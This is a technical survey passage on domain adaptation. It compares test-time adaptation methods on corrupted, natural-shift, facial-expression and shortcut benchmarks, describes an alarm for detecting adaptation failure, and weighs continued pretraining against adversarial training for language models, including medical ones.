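| No adaptation | 44.3 | 12.8 | 39.2 | 39.5 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 27.5 | 19.0 | 39.6 | 27.6 |
| TENT, online | 21.7 | 17.9 | 37.6 | 22.7 |
| SHOT, online | 21.0 | 14.8 | 35.5 | 17.8 |
| T3A | 40.3 | 12.5 | 35.7 | 31.0 |
| MEMO, episodic | 38.1 | 10.8 | 37.6 | 39.4 |

CIFAR-10.1 contains about 2,000 new photographs, collected to resemble the original CIFAR-10 test set as closely as possible. TENT halved the error on corrupted images but raised it from 12.8 to 17.9 percent on the new photographs. Re-estimating the normalization statistics alone gave an error of 19.0 percent, so this step probably caused most of the increase, and TENT's training for confidence then lowered the error by about a point.

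MEMO lowered the error on CIFAR-10.1 to 10.8 percent, which is about 40 fewer mistakes. Part of this small gain could come from using labels to choose among so many steps. However, *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gain on ImageNet-V2 without using target labels. MEMO raised accuracy from 58.7 percent to between 62.0 and 63.1 percent, depending on which of four rules was used to choose the settings. TENT reached only 58.9 percent, even when its settings were chosen using target labels.

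The gains on Office-Home are small. The best method, SHOT, reduced error by 3.7 points, and re-estimating statistics made no useful difference. The gains are much larger on PACS, which contains photographs, artistic images, cartoons and sketches. Burns and Steinhardt argue that re-estimation mainly corrects texture and style, because image networks respond mostly to these. That fits the PACS results, but Office-Home also contains different styles, so the explanation is incomplete.

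Carrying the adapted model over from one batch to the next could raise error even with ideal tuning. Averaged over the four datasets in the table, error was 34.0 percent without adaptation, 41.6 percent with online CoTTA and 66.6 percent with online MEMO. Episodic MEMO, which resets the model after each batch, averaged 31.5 percent.

*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 methods. Re-estimating statistics, alone or as part of another method, again helped less on Office-Home and DomainNet than on corrupted images. When online methods went over the target images ten times, they became competitive on corrupted images with SHOT and other methods designed to train on a whole target dataset, but they still lagged behind on Office-Home and DomainNet. Collecting the target images before adapting may therefore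 work better than adapting as they arrive.

### When one class dominates the stream

Benchmarks usually shuffle their images, but a camera may photograph the same herd of deer for an hour. Zhao and colleagues tested such conditions both by sampling uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images with very uneven class proportions and by reordering the CIFAR-10-C stream so that images of the same class tended to arrive together.

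| Error (%) | CIFAR-10, very uneven classes | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, similar classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 7.8 | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 77.8 | 27.5 | 79.9 |
| TENT, online | 76.3 | 21.7 | 79.6 |
| SHOT, online | 39.1 | 21.0 | 51.2 |
| T3A | 15.9 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| NOTE, online | 9.0 | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| MEMO, episodic | 0.1 | 38.1 | 12.7 |

Re-estimating the statistics raised the network's error on undamaged images from 7.8 percent to 77.8 percent. This is the same failure as with the all-cat batch in the previous section. The last two columns contain the same images in a different order, and the change in order alone turned a gain of 17 points into a loss of 36.

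Burns and Steinhardt found a partial remedy, which is to re-estimate the statistics only in the earlier layers of a network. Those layers respond to edges and colors, which all classes share, while later layers respond to features of particular classes. In a network with 37 batch normalization layers, they re-estimated the statistics in all but the last 16, and accuracy stayed high even when every image came from one class. Skipping the first layers instead of the last did not help.

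NOTE was designed for streams like these. It stores earlier images, balanced across predicted classes, and trains on those instead of the latest batch. It also uses the saved statistics unless an image differs strongly from them. It lost little accuracy when similar classes arrived together, and it still recovered much of the accuracy lost to corruption.

MEMO's results look even better, but they may be misleading. Zhao and colleagues suggest that MEMO does well because it adapts to individual images, but their version combines the updates from a whole batch before changing the network. If nearly every image in a batch is a cat, a network that has collapsed to predicting "cat" for every image is nearly always right. Using the true labels to choose the adaptation step can then select this collapsed network. That would explain why MEMO's error on corrupted images fell from 38.1 to 12.7 percent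 when similar classes arrived together, although the images were no easier. The result on CIFAR-10.1 is better evidence for MEMO because its classes are not grouped.

### Choosing settings and a starting network

Most methods have several settings, and a poor choice can greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, TENT with one step per batch reached 73.3 percent accuracy at a learning rate of 0.005 but 26.7 percent at 0.05. Across the settings that Zhao and colleagues tried, TENT's accuracy varied by 59 points and SHOT's by 64.

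True labels do not fully solve this problem for online methods. When Zhao and colleagues used labels to pick SHOT's best step on each batch, accuracy rose over the first few batches and then fell quickly. The parameters that suit one batch best can be a poor starting point for the next, so they also searched over learning rates and numbers of steps in their online test.

Cygert and colleagues compared ways to choose settings for seven adaptation methods without target labels, using five datasets. None was reliable. Choosing the settings that gave the most confident predictions worked worst for methods that already train for confidence. It left TENT with 8.2 percent accuracy on part of DomainNet, compared with 52.2 percent when labels guided the choice. Accuracy on held-out source images was a safer guide because it clearly separated collapsed networks from working ones, but it often missed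 the best settings and requires access to source data.

The length of the test stream also affects accuracy. With settings chosen on another dataset, TENT reached 59.6 percent accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. After ten repetitions of the stream, settings chosen the same way gave 28.7 percent, although other settings still reached 60.4 percent.

Tuning on 100 randomly chosen, labeled target images usually gave results within 1 point of tuning on all the labels. Most users can label that many with little effort, and they can also use the labels to check whether adaptation hurts. On the DomainNet images, the unadapted network scored 54.7 percent, and only one of the six tunable methods beat it, even with ideal settings. A hundred labels can be enough to detect a collapse, but not a loss of a point or two.

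The gain also depends on the starting network. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, saved versions of the same network that did better on corrupted images before adaptation also did better afterward, and SHOT made some of the weakest ones worse. Networks trained with strong augmentation started out much better and gained little from adaptation, but still did best afterward. As with the hospital slides, augmentation seems to fix many of the same errors as adaptation.

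Changing the type of normalization does not reliably prevent failures. TENT raised the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 30.9 to 36.8 percent in a network with group normalization, but lowered it from 14.2 to 8.1 percent in a small vision transformer with layer normalization.

### CLIP gains more from extra views than from training

In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 methods on one version of CLIP. Their natural shifts are four datasets that use ImageNet classes: sketches, artistic and other renditions, photographs selected because an earlier network misclassified them, and ImageNet-V2.

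| Accuracy (%) | Original ImageNet | Four natural shifts | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.7 | 57.2 | 25.5 |
| TPS | 70.3 | 63.0 | 27.4 |
| DoTA | 70.7 | 62.5 | 25.8 |
| ZERO | 68.9 | 60.9 | 23.0 |
| TPT | 68.9 | 59.9 | 25.6 |
| C-TPT | 65.9 | 55.6 | 24.8 |
| DeYO | – | 57.9 | 35.0 |

For each image, TPT makes many altered copies, keeps those with confident predictions, and adjusts the text description of each class so that the average prediction over those copies becomes more confident. It restores the original descriptions before the next image. TPS, the best method on natural shifts, uses the same kind of copies but directly adjusts each class's description vector.

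TPS gained 5.8 points on the shifted images and 3.6 points on the original ImageNet test set, so it narrowed the gap between them by only 2.2 points. The gain on shifted images is still useful, but much of it comes from better predictions on photographs in general.

The extra copies seem to matter more than the training. ZERO makes similar copies and takes a vote among the confident predictions, without changing any parameters, and it scored a point higher than TPT. Huang and colleagues found that more copies raised TPS's accuracy by 7.5 points with a single training step. Using 20 steps instead of one raised TPT's accuracy from 52.0 to 56.1 percent, but took 15 times as long. When TPT kept its changes from one image to the next, accuracy fell to about 3 percent.

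Different methods do well on corrupted images. DeYO, which adjusts normalization layers and learns from images that pass a reliability check, did best on corrupted images but gained less than a point on natural shifts. Two methods scored below 5 percent on corrupted images, where zero-shot CLIP scored 25.5 percent. C-TPT and HisTPT did worse than zero-shot CLIP on both kinds of shift.

The ranking changed again on ten specialized tasks, such as recognizing car models, flowers and land use. OnZeta, which estimates class frequencies from earlier images, averaged 69.4 percent accuracy, compared with 65.2 for TPS and 63.8 for zero-shot CLIP. A stream of photographs can show how images are distributed across an unfamiliar set of classes, which copies of a single photograph cannot.

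CLIP also handled uneven streams better than the networks in TTAB. When images of the same class arrived together, most adapted versions stayed close to zero-shot accuracy instead of collapsing. MOON, a method designed for such streams, gained more as the grouping became stronger. It uses the fact that if the last twenty photographs were probably deer, the next one probably is too.

### Facial expressions

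Classes mostly keep the same meaning across CLIP's test sets, but facial-expression datasets also differ in the people they show and in how annotators interpret a face. Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation for Facial Expression Recognition under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, trained a large vision transformer on one of three datasets and tested eight methods on the others. The ceiling in this table is the accuracy of a network trained on the target dataset's labels.

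| Target accuracy (%) | No adaptation | TENT | SHOT | T3A | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet to RAF-DB | 72.2 | 74.8 | 70.5 | 74.3 | 92.9 |
| AffectNet to FERPlus | 58.8 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 66.3 | 85.2 |
| RAF-DB to AffectNet | 49.5 | 49.0 | 56.5 | 49.1 | 66.2 |
| RAF-DB to FERPlus | 74.5 | 74.9 | 60.3 | 75.6 | 85.2 |
| FERPlus to AffectNet | 41.8 | 39.7 | 53.2 | 43.2 | 66.2 |
| FERPlus to RAF-DB | 81.0 | 80.4 | 67.1 | 79.8 | 92.9 |

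SHOT gained 11.3 points when adapting a network trained on FERPlus to AffectNet, a relative gain of 47 percent, but lost 13.9 points when adapting it to RAF-DB, a relative gain of −117 percent. A user with the FERPlus network would have had no target labels to show which result to expect.

Turnbull and colleagues attribute the pattern to label noise and the distance between datasets. AffectNet's labels are noisy, and its annotators agreed on only 60.7 percent of the faces in a sample. TENT improved accuracy when the source was AffectNet and the target was cleaner, but reduced it when AffectNet was the target. SHOT, by contrast, gained only when AffectNet was the target. T3A gained most between AffectNet and FERPlus, the two datasets whose features were furthest apart.

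These rules only partly fit the table. The distance between AffectNet and FERPlus is the same in both directions, but T3A gained 7.5 points in one and 1.4 in the other. Noisy target labels can't affect adaptation, because no method uses them. They can affect the measured score, or they may be a sign that the faces are hard to read. If so, TENT would often make wrong predictions more confident, since accuracy before adaptation was only 41.8 percent.

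Class mix may explain SHOT's results better than a shift between datasets. SHOT lost 23 points on RAF-DB and 18 on FERPlus even when the network had trained on the same dataset, so such a shift cannot be the main cause. It lost less than 3 points in the same test on AffectNet. SHOT assumes a fairly even class mix, which would do harm if most faces in a test set are happy or neutral. Turnbull and colleagues do not report the mix of emotions in their test sets, so this is a guess. They also used one learning rate for every method, which may have suited some better than others.

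Differences in method also help explain why CLIP's gains look steadier. TPS and TPT adapt to each photograph separately and then discard the changes. Most methods in the facial-expression study learned from batches of 16 faces and carried the changes forward, so their results depended more on which faces were in the same batch and on whether earlier predictions were right.

### Detecting that adaptation is failing

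A user without labels needs a warning when accuracy drops. The model's average confidence is a poor warning sign because TENT raises it by design. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues designed an alarm that also uses 1,000 labeled source examples (*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, 2025).

The alarm divides predictions into confident and uncertain ones. The error rate on the target is then

$$\text{error} = \text{uncertain} - \text{uncertain but right} + \text{confident but wrong}$$

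where each term is a share of all predictions. Only the first term can be measured without target labels. Schirmer and colleagues subtract the share of *source* examples that are uncertain but right and leave out the last term. Suppose a detector is wrong on 10 percent of source slides, and another 6 percent are uncertain but right. If 30 percent of its predictions at the new hospital are uncertain, the estimated error is at least 24 percent. The alarm sounds when this lower estimate, averaged over the whole stream so far, exceeds the source error by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5 points. Statistical margins for sampling error limit the chance of a false alarm, which they set at 20 percent over the entire stream.

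After each adaptation step, the program runs the adapted model on the labeled source examples and recalculates the boundary between confident and uncertain predictions. This is probably why the alarm can detect a collapse. If the model labels everything a cat with full confidence, most source examples are misclassified, and the new boundary counts even confident predictions as uncertain. In a test where a very high learning rate made TENT predict a single class, the alarm went off soon after the collapse.

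The alarm also worked on natural shifts over time. With several adaptation methods, it went off for school portraits from later years, where the error had risen past the limit. It did not go off for newer satellite images, where the error was rising but remained within the limit. On heavily corrupted ImageNet images, it went off within 25 batches.

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of predictions that are uncertain but right rises from source to target by no more than the share of target predictions that are confident but wrong. This assumption held in nearly all the tests after a short initial period, but checking it requires target labels. Confidence was also a weak signal for T3A, so Schirmer and colleagues used the distance from each image to its nearest class prototype instead.

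Averaging over the whole stream can delay the warning. If a model has a 10 percent error rate for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50 percent, the average takes another 143 batches to pass 15 percent, and allowing for sampling error would lengthen the delay. A user who expects sudden failures could restart the average regularly, though each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

The alarm also compares the adapted model with the original model's performance on the source, not on the target. It can therefore go off when adaptation is helping but the shift is severe. This happened when TENT lowered the error on increasingly noisy images but could not keep it within the limit. Turning adaptation off would have made those predictions worse. To find out whether the adaptation or the shift set off the alarm, the user still has to label some target images and run both models on them.

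## Should language models be adapted by continued pretraining or adversarial training?

Continued pretraining is usually the better choice. In a direct comparison on product reviews, it gained about 1 point over standard training, while adversarial training lost about 2. Continued pretraining helps most when the target text is unfamiliar to the model. With recent large models it often makes little difference, and some versions adapted to medicine answer questions worse than the general models they came from.

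### What the two methods teach a model

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. BERT and RoBERTa, two older models often used for text classification, learned by *masked-word prediction*. A program hides about 15 percent of the tokens in a passage, and the model guesses them from the words on both sides. Chat models such as Llama and Qwen learn by *next-word prediction*, so they see only the words that come before. The two losses are

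$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log p(w_i \mid \text{visible tokens}), \qquad L_{\text{next}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden tokens and $T$ is the length of the passage. Continued pretraining uses the same loss on unlabeled target text. Developers then fine-tune the model on the source labels as usual.

Suppose a classifier is trained on published case reports but has to work on hospital notes, where doctors write "SOB" for shortness of breath. In thousands of notes, "SOB" appears near words such as "wheezing" and "oxygen". To predict those words, a language model has to represent "SOB" much as it represents "breathless", so a classifier trained on case reports can then use the abbreviation too.

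Adversarial training instead adds DANN's domain head to the text model and trains the model to produce similar features for notes and case reports. The abbreviation "SOB" identifies a text as a note, so ignoring it may be the easiest way to make the features similar. The adversarial loss doesn't require the model to learn what the abbreviation means.

### Which kinds of text helped

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known test of continued pretraining in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They trained a separate copy of RoBERTa further on each of four kinds of text: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. Each copy made one pass through 2 to 8 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each one on two classification tasks from its domain.

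As a control, they repeated the experiment with text from an unrelated domain, such as computer science papers for the news tasks. If extra training helped regardless of its content, these models should have improved too. They also tried a version that needed less compute, which continued pretraining only on the task's own training texts, without the labels.

| Test score (F1) | Standard fine-tuning | Text from the domain | Unrelated text | The task's own text |
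|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical: chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| Biomedical: roles of sentences in abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| Computer science: reasons for citations | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Computer science: relations between terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| News: partisan articles | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 |
| News: topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
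| Reviews: helpfulness | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| Reviews: opinions of films | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 |

Text from the right domain raised the score by about 8 points on average in computer science and by about 1 point in each of the other domains. Unrelated text lowered it on five of the eight tasks, so the content of the text matters. The largest gain, 12.4 points on citations, is also one of the least certain, because that test set has only 139 examples and the baseline's standard deviation across runs was 5.8 points.

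On five tasks, training on the task's own text gave better results than training on the much larger domain collection. A developer with little computing power may therefore need only a few thousand well-chosen texts.

However, the fine-tuning labels in these experiments came from the target domain itself, so the experiments don't involve transfer from a source domain to a target domain. The situation is like that of a hospital that has labeled some of its own notes and wants to make use of the rest.

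### When the labels come from somewhere else

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Contextualized Embeddings for Sequence Labeling*, Han and Eisenstein (2019) trained BERT to label the part of speech of each word in 20th-century English, then tested it on English from the 15th to 17th centuries. Spelling varied widely in that period, and some common words have since disappeared. A standard BERT tagger mislabeled "thee" 216 times out of 272.

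Masked-word prediction on unlabeled old texts, mixed with modern ones, raised accuracy from 85.3 to 89.8 percent. This closed 33 percent of the gap to a model trained on labeled old texts, which reached 98.8 percent. Almost all of the improvement came from words not in the modern training set, where accuracy rose from 71.1 to 86.8 percent. On the other words it rose only from 90.4 to 90.8 percent.

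Many of the remaining errors came from different labeling rules. The modern annotators gave "to" its own tag, while the annotators of the old texts sometimes tagged it as a preposition. Pretraining on more unlabeled text from the period could not have taught the model this difference, because it is in the labels and not in the text.

The method also helped on tweets. A model trained to find names in labeled news articles had an F1 score of 57.7 on tweets. Adding masked-word prediction on a million extra tweets raised the score to 60.0, which closed 35 percent of the gap to the ceiling of 64.3.

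Han and Eisenstein did not test adversarial training, but Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021) compared it with continued pretraining in *UDALM*, using BERT and Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. They trained the model to tell positive from negative reviews with 2,000 labeled reviews from one category (the source) and up to 20,000 unlabeled reviews from another (the target), then tested it on the target. The table shows the average result for each target across its three possible sources.

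| Target accuracy (%) | Standard fine-tuning | Adversarial training | Continued pretraining | Continued pretraining, then mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 88.8 | 85.7 | 89.5 | 90.6 |
| DVDs | 88.0 | 85.1 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Electronics | 90.8 | 88.9 | 91.6 | 92.8 |
| Kitchen appliances | 92.1 | 91.0 | 93.1 | 93.8 |
| Average | 89.9 | 87.7 | 90.8 | 91.7 |

Adversarial training did worse than standard fine-tuning on all 12 transfers, even though it had two advantages. It started from the model that had already had continued pretraining, and it finished 3.1 points below that starting point. It was also the only method whose settings Karouzos and colleagues tuned carefully.

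The last column, their own method, keeps predicting hidden words in target reviews while the model learns from the source labels:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{masked}}$$

Each batch held eight target reviews for every source review, and $\alpha$ was the source's share, 1/9. The mixed loss also served as a stopping criterion that needed no target labels. Stopping training when it was lowest gave 91.7 percent accuracy, compared with 91.3 percent for stopping at the lowest source loss.

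Karouzos and colleagues traced part of the adversarial failure to the training objective, which rewards the encoder most when the domain head is confidently wrong about every review. But if the head labels every book review as a kitchen review and every kitchen review as a book review, the encoder's features still separate the two domains perfectly. The researchers saw this happen in their experiments, and only extensive tuning prevented it.

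Models whose features were more similar across domains were not necessarily more accurate either. Continued pretraining alone made the domains about as hard to tell apart as adversarial training did, though its objective does not target this. The mixed loss gave the highest accuracy but left the domains nearly as easy to tell apart as after standard fine-tuning. Contrastive pretraining on images showed the same pattern.

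In other experiments, adversarial training did less harm. Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, trained on three categories of Amazon reviews and tested on the fourth. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, scored 89.5 percent with standard training and either 89.3 or 89.6 with adversarial training, depending on which layer the domain head was attached to. On Twitter rumor detection, its F1 fell from 62.3 to 61.4 or 61.7. The full-size BERT lost 0.2 to 0.8 points across the two tasks. The adversarial loss had a weight of only 0.003, which probably limited its effect.

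A method that used no target text did better. Wright and Augenstein trained one model for each source domain and a shared model, then averaged their predictions. The averaged predictions scored 89.9 percent on reviews and 64.1 on rumors.

### Do medical models beat the models they came from?

Developers have applied continued pretraining to much larger models, especially in medicine. They take a general model such as Llama, train it on research articles from the PubMed database or on clinical guidelines, and report higher scores on medical exam questions. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared each of seven such models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the general model it was built from.

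The wording of a prompt can change a model's score a lot, and the best wording for one model is often not the best for another. Jeong and colleagues therefore searched for the best prompt for each model separately. They counted a win or a loss only if the difference was statistically significant. When the prompt included three solved examples, the medical model won 12.1 percent of the comparisons, tied 49.8 percent and lost 38.2 percent.

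They then repeated the test without solved examples under the looser rules common in earlier papers, choosing the prompt to suit the medical model and counting any higher accuracy as a win. The medical models won 70.5 percent of comparisons under these rules and 9.4 percent under the strict ones. Much of the published benefit may therefore come from how researchers ran the comparison.

BioMistral-7B was the only model that won more often than it lost both with solved examples and without them, and its scores were fairly low. Two medical models for images and text showed no consistent improvement either.

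*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to ten medical models and went beyond exam questions by adding questions about real clinical notes. With three solved examples, the medical models won 8 of 30 comparisons on notes, tied 5 and lost 17. Without examples, two of the 70-billion-parameter models did much better, winning at least three quarters of the time. Both came from a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions, and their medical training included conversations, so they may have learned how to answer a question rather than more about medicine.

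Fine-tuning both models on labeled questions reduces this problem, because both learn the expected answer format. After fine-tuning, the medical models led by an average of 1.6 points on exam-style questions but had no significant lead on clinical notes.

### Recent models: knowledge, style and forgetting

A developer might expect better results from continued pretraining in a language other than English, because a general model has probably been trained on less medical text in that language. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen chat models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. They then blended each new model's parameters with those of the original to preserve the original's ability to follow instructions.

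The models learned to sound like German doctors faster than they gained medical knowledge. A language model acting as judge compared their answers from before and after training. At the median, the models reached 90 percent of their gain in these ratings after 1.7 billion tokens, and 90 percent of their gain in accuracy on medical questions after 3.5 billion. With so few models, the difference in speed could be due to chance (p = 0.06). But ratings of clarity and helpfulness also leveled off early, while ratings of factual accuracy kept rising.

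The gains in knowledge were modest. Only two of the eight models scored higher than the originals on health conversations graded with physicians' checklists. Doll and colleagues suggest that letting a model look up trusted medical sources is probably more effective when factual precision matters most.

Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, found similarly small gains on software engineering text such as bug reports and forum posts. They trained 16 models on 3.3 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned them on 20 tasks. The average score rose from 71.0 to 72.9, but few individual gains were consistent across tasks. The scores of two Llama 3.2 models fell by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

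The large version of RoBERTa gained the most, 9.4 points. It started at 57.4, far below the smaller version's 71.1, so the extra training may have mainly fixed a problem with fine-tuning. New models trained from scratch on the same text scored 9.4 points below the existing models on average.

Training on new text can also overwrite what a model has already learned, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Peña and Herbold tested for this with general language tasks. Models trained by next-word prediction gained 2.0 points on average, but most of those trained by masked-word prediction scored lower than before, by up to 5.6 points. Such scores can be unstable. The large version of ModernBERT, which had the biggest drop, was 1.1 points above its original score after 2.9 billion tokens and 5.6 points below it after 3.3 billion.

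Other recent tests found little forgetting. Doll and colleagues saw no serious loss on general tasks after blending the models. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated models with newer text, and every model's average over 13 general tasks stayed within 1 point of its original score. The clearest exception was a test of common sense, where models that had learned the most new facts tended to lose the most. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) notes that a stable average can also hide losses on particular questions. The usual precaution is to mix some general text into the new training data.

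Continued pretraining on unlabeled text may preserve accuracy on the original domain better than training on target labels. Han and Eisenstein's tagger kept its 98.2 percent accuracy on modern English after masked-word prediction on old texts. Fine-tuning on labeled old texts lowered it to 92.4 percent.

### Adapting a model without changing it

Many developers now leave the language model unchanged, use it to turn each text into a list of numbers, and train only a small network on top. Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) tested feature matching in this setting in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* They trained the small network on labeled restaurant and product reviews and applied it to film reviews and financial news. They compared three sizes of Qwen3 with FinBERT, a much smaller model with extra training on financial text.

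On film reviews, nothing helped. The largest gain for any model was 0.003 in macro F1, and several settings lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.03. The results on financial news were much more varied:

| Macro F1 on financial news | Qwen3, 0.6B | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
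| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive loss on source labels | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |

MMD, like CORAL, compares the two sets of features directly, without a domain head. The contrastive loss pulls together source reviews that share a label.

Tran and colleagues conclude that feature matching helps a model with little prior exposure to the target domain and that DANN harms a model already trained on that domain. Feature matching raised the smallest Qwen model's score from 0.309 to 0.637, while DANN lowered FinBERT's from 0.902 to 0.796.

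The evidence for this is weak because the financial test has only 93 examples. FinBERT's drop is about ten more mistakes, and every result except those for the 8B model comes from a single run. The methods were also tested on the same 93 examples they adapted to.

The small model's gain may not reflect any knowledge of finance either. A model that called every example negative would score about 0.28 on this test, so the unadapted model's score of 0.309 suggests that it gave nearly every example the same label. Moving its decision threshold might have fixed much of that. The contrastive loss, which itself uses no target text, raised the score to 0.549.

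### Does prior coverage explain the pattern?

Unlabeled text may help only if the model hasn't already been trained on enough similar text. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. RoBERTa gained most on computer science papers, whose vocabulary differed greatly from that of its original training text, and gained nothing on news topics. Nearly all of the BERT tagger's improvement was on words missing from its labeled data. Public collections used to train general models often include PubMed, so continued pretraining may have repeated articles the medical models had already been trained on. Sagawa and colleagues suspected the same cause when continued pretraining failed to help on comments and reviews in WILDS.

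The explanation is hard to test because many developers don't disclose their training data, so researchers tend to infer coverage from the results it is supposed to explain. Loss on target text is an imperfect measure of coverage. RoBERTa's loss before adaptation was higher on Amazon reviews (2.10) than on computer science papers (1.63), but adapting to the reviews brought much smaller gains. Reviews may be harder to predict, even for a model trained on millions of them.

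A model's prior knowledge of the target domain doesn't explain every result. RoBERTa's original training included news, but continued pretraining on the task's own articles raised its score on partisan news from 86.6 to 90.4, although that test has only 65 examples. The largest Qwen model scored 0.421 on financial news with standard training and 0.944 when Tran and colleagues used all three losses to adapt the small network first to film reviews and then to finance. The language model was the same in both cases, so its prior knowledge of finance cannot explain the difference.

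Coverage also explains ties between medical and general models better than it explains the medical models' losses. If the medical models had only reread what they already knew, they should have matched the general models, but they did significantly worse in more than a third of the comparisons with solved examples. Further training probably damaged another ability, such as following prompts.

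## Can unlabeled target data undo a learned shortcut?

Unlabeled target data can undo a learned shortcut, but only with extra information, such as a few target labels or an assumption that identifies the right feature. Without that information, training on target images can make a model rely more on the shortcut.

The usual test is Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographed birds onto pictures of land or water. The model has to separate waterbirds from landbirds. In 95 percent of the training images the background matches the bird, so the background predicts the label almost as well as the bird does. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) made the problem harder by removing the other 5 percent. A network trained the standard way on the remaining images got 60.5 percent of target images right on average, but only 7.0 percent in the worst combination of bird and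 background, where guessing would have scored 50 percent.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

When every bird in the source data matches its background, a network can classify all source images correctly, including held-out ones, using either the bird or the background. The same was true of cell shape and background in the earlier slide example.

Suppose the developers now get 100 unlabeled target photos, 25 of each combination. The two rules give the same answer on 50 of them and opposite answers on the other 50. The developers can therefore see which images the choice of rule affects, but not which rule is right. Someone who wanted to sort pictures by landscape could have supplied the same training images, labels and unlabeled photos, and then the background rule would be correct. A method that uses only this data must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one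 of them.

### Why training for confidence can strengthen the shortcut

Consider a classifier that adds up two clues. The bird's shape contributes +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background contributes +3 for water and −3 for land. The total is the log-odds of "waterbird":

| Photo | Score | Probability of "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 4 | 98% |
| Waterbird on land | −2 | 12% |
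| Landbird on water | 2 | 88% |
| Landbird on land | −4 | 2% |

The model gets both mismatched photos wrong with 88 percent confidence. Entropy minimization, the training step in TENT, makes it more confident. For the mismatched photos, it does this by raising the weight on background and lowering the weight on shape. For the matching photos, raising either weight would also increase confidence, but the model is already 98 percent sure of them, so their gradient is only about a third as strong. Overall, the background weight rises and the shape weight shrinks toward zero.

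If the weights start the other way around, with 3 for shape and 1 for background, the scores still have sizes 4 and 2. The model is as confident about every photo as before, but now it is always right, and the same training reduces the weight on background. In this example, training favors whichever feature starts with the larger weight.

Pseudo-labels have the same effect, because the model labels the waterbird on land "landbird" and then trains on that label. A confidence threshold of 95 percent would exclude the mismatched photos, but the remaining ones fit both rules, so training on them raises both weights equally and leaves the wrong predictions unchanged. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proved that, with a simplified loss, pseudo-labeling that renews its labels after every step makes the same updates as entropy minimization.

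Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, point out that entropy can't distinguish two models that are equally sure of opposite labels, because a prediction of 90 percent has the same entropy as one of 10 percent. They also ran DeYO, a test-time method based on entropy, five times on blurred ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was almost the same each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 percent. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 34.6 percent. Blur is not a shortcut, but the experiment shows that low entropy is a poor indicator of accuracy.

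### Shortcuts in the TTAB benchmark

TTAB, Zhao and colleagues' comparison of test-time methods, includes two shortcut datasets, ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds. ColoredMNIST contains red and blue digits in two classes. The digit agrees with the label 75 percent of the time, and how often the color agrees with it depends on the domain. TTAB uses the ordinary version of Waterbirds.

| Error (%), lower is better | ColoredMNIST | Waterbirds, worst group |
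|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 85.6 | 29.1 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 83.9 | 38.1 |
| TENT, online | 84.3 | 24.2 |
| SHOT, online | 89.7 | 27.0 |
| T3A | 88.1 | 22.3 |
| NOTE, online | 83.4 | 43.3 |
| Test-time training, online | 67.1 | 24.0 |

On ColoredMNIST every method did worse than guessing, which has an error of 50 percent. The initial error of 85.6 percent means that the network relies on color and that the link between color and label is reversed in the target. Swapping the network's two answers would lower the error to 14.4 percent, but nothing in the unlabeled digits indicates that they need swapping. Test-time training came closest to 50 percent, probably because color doesn't help with its rotation task, so the network has to use shape.

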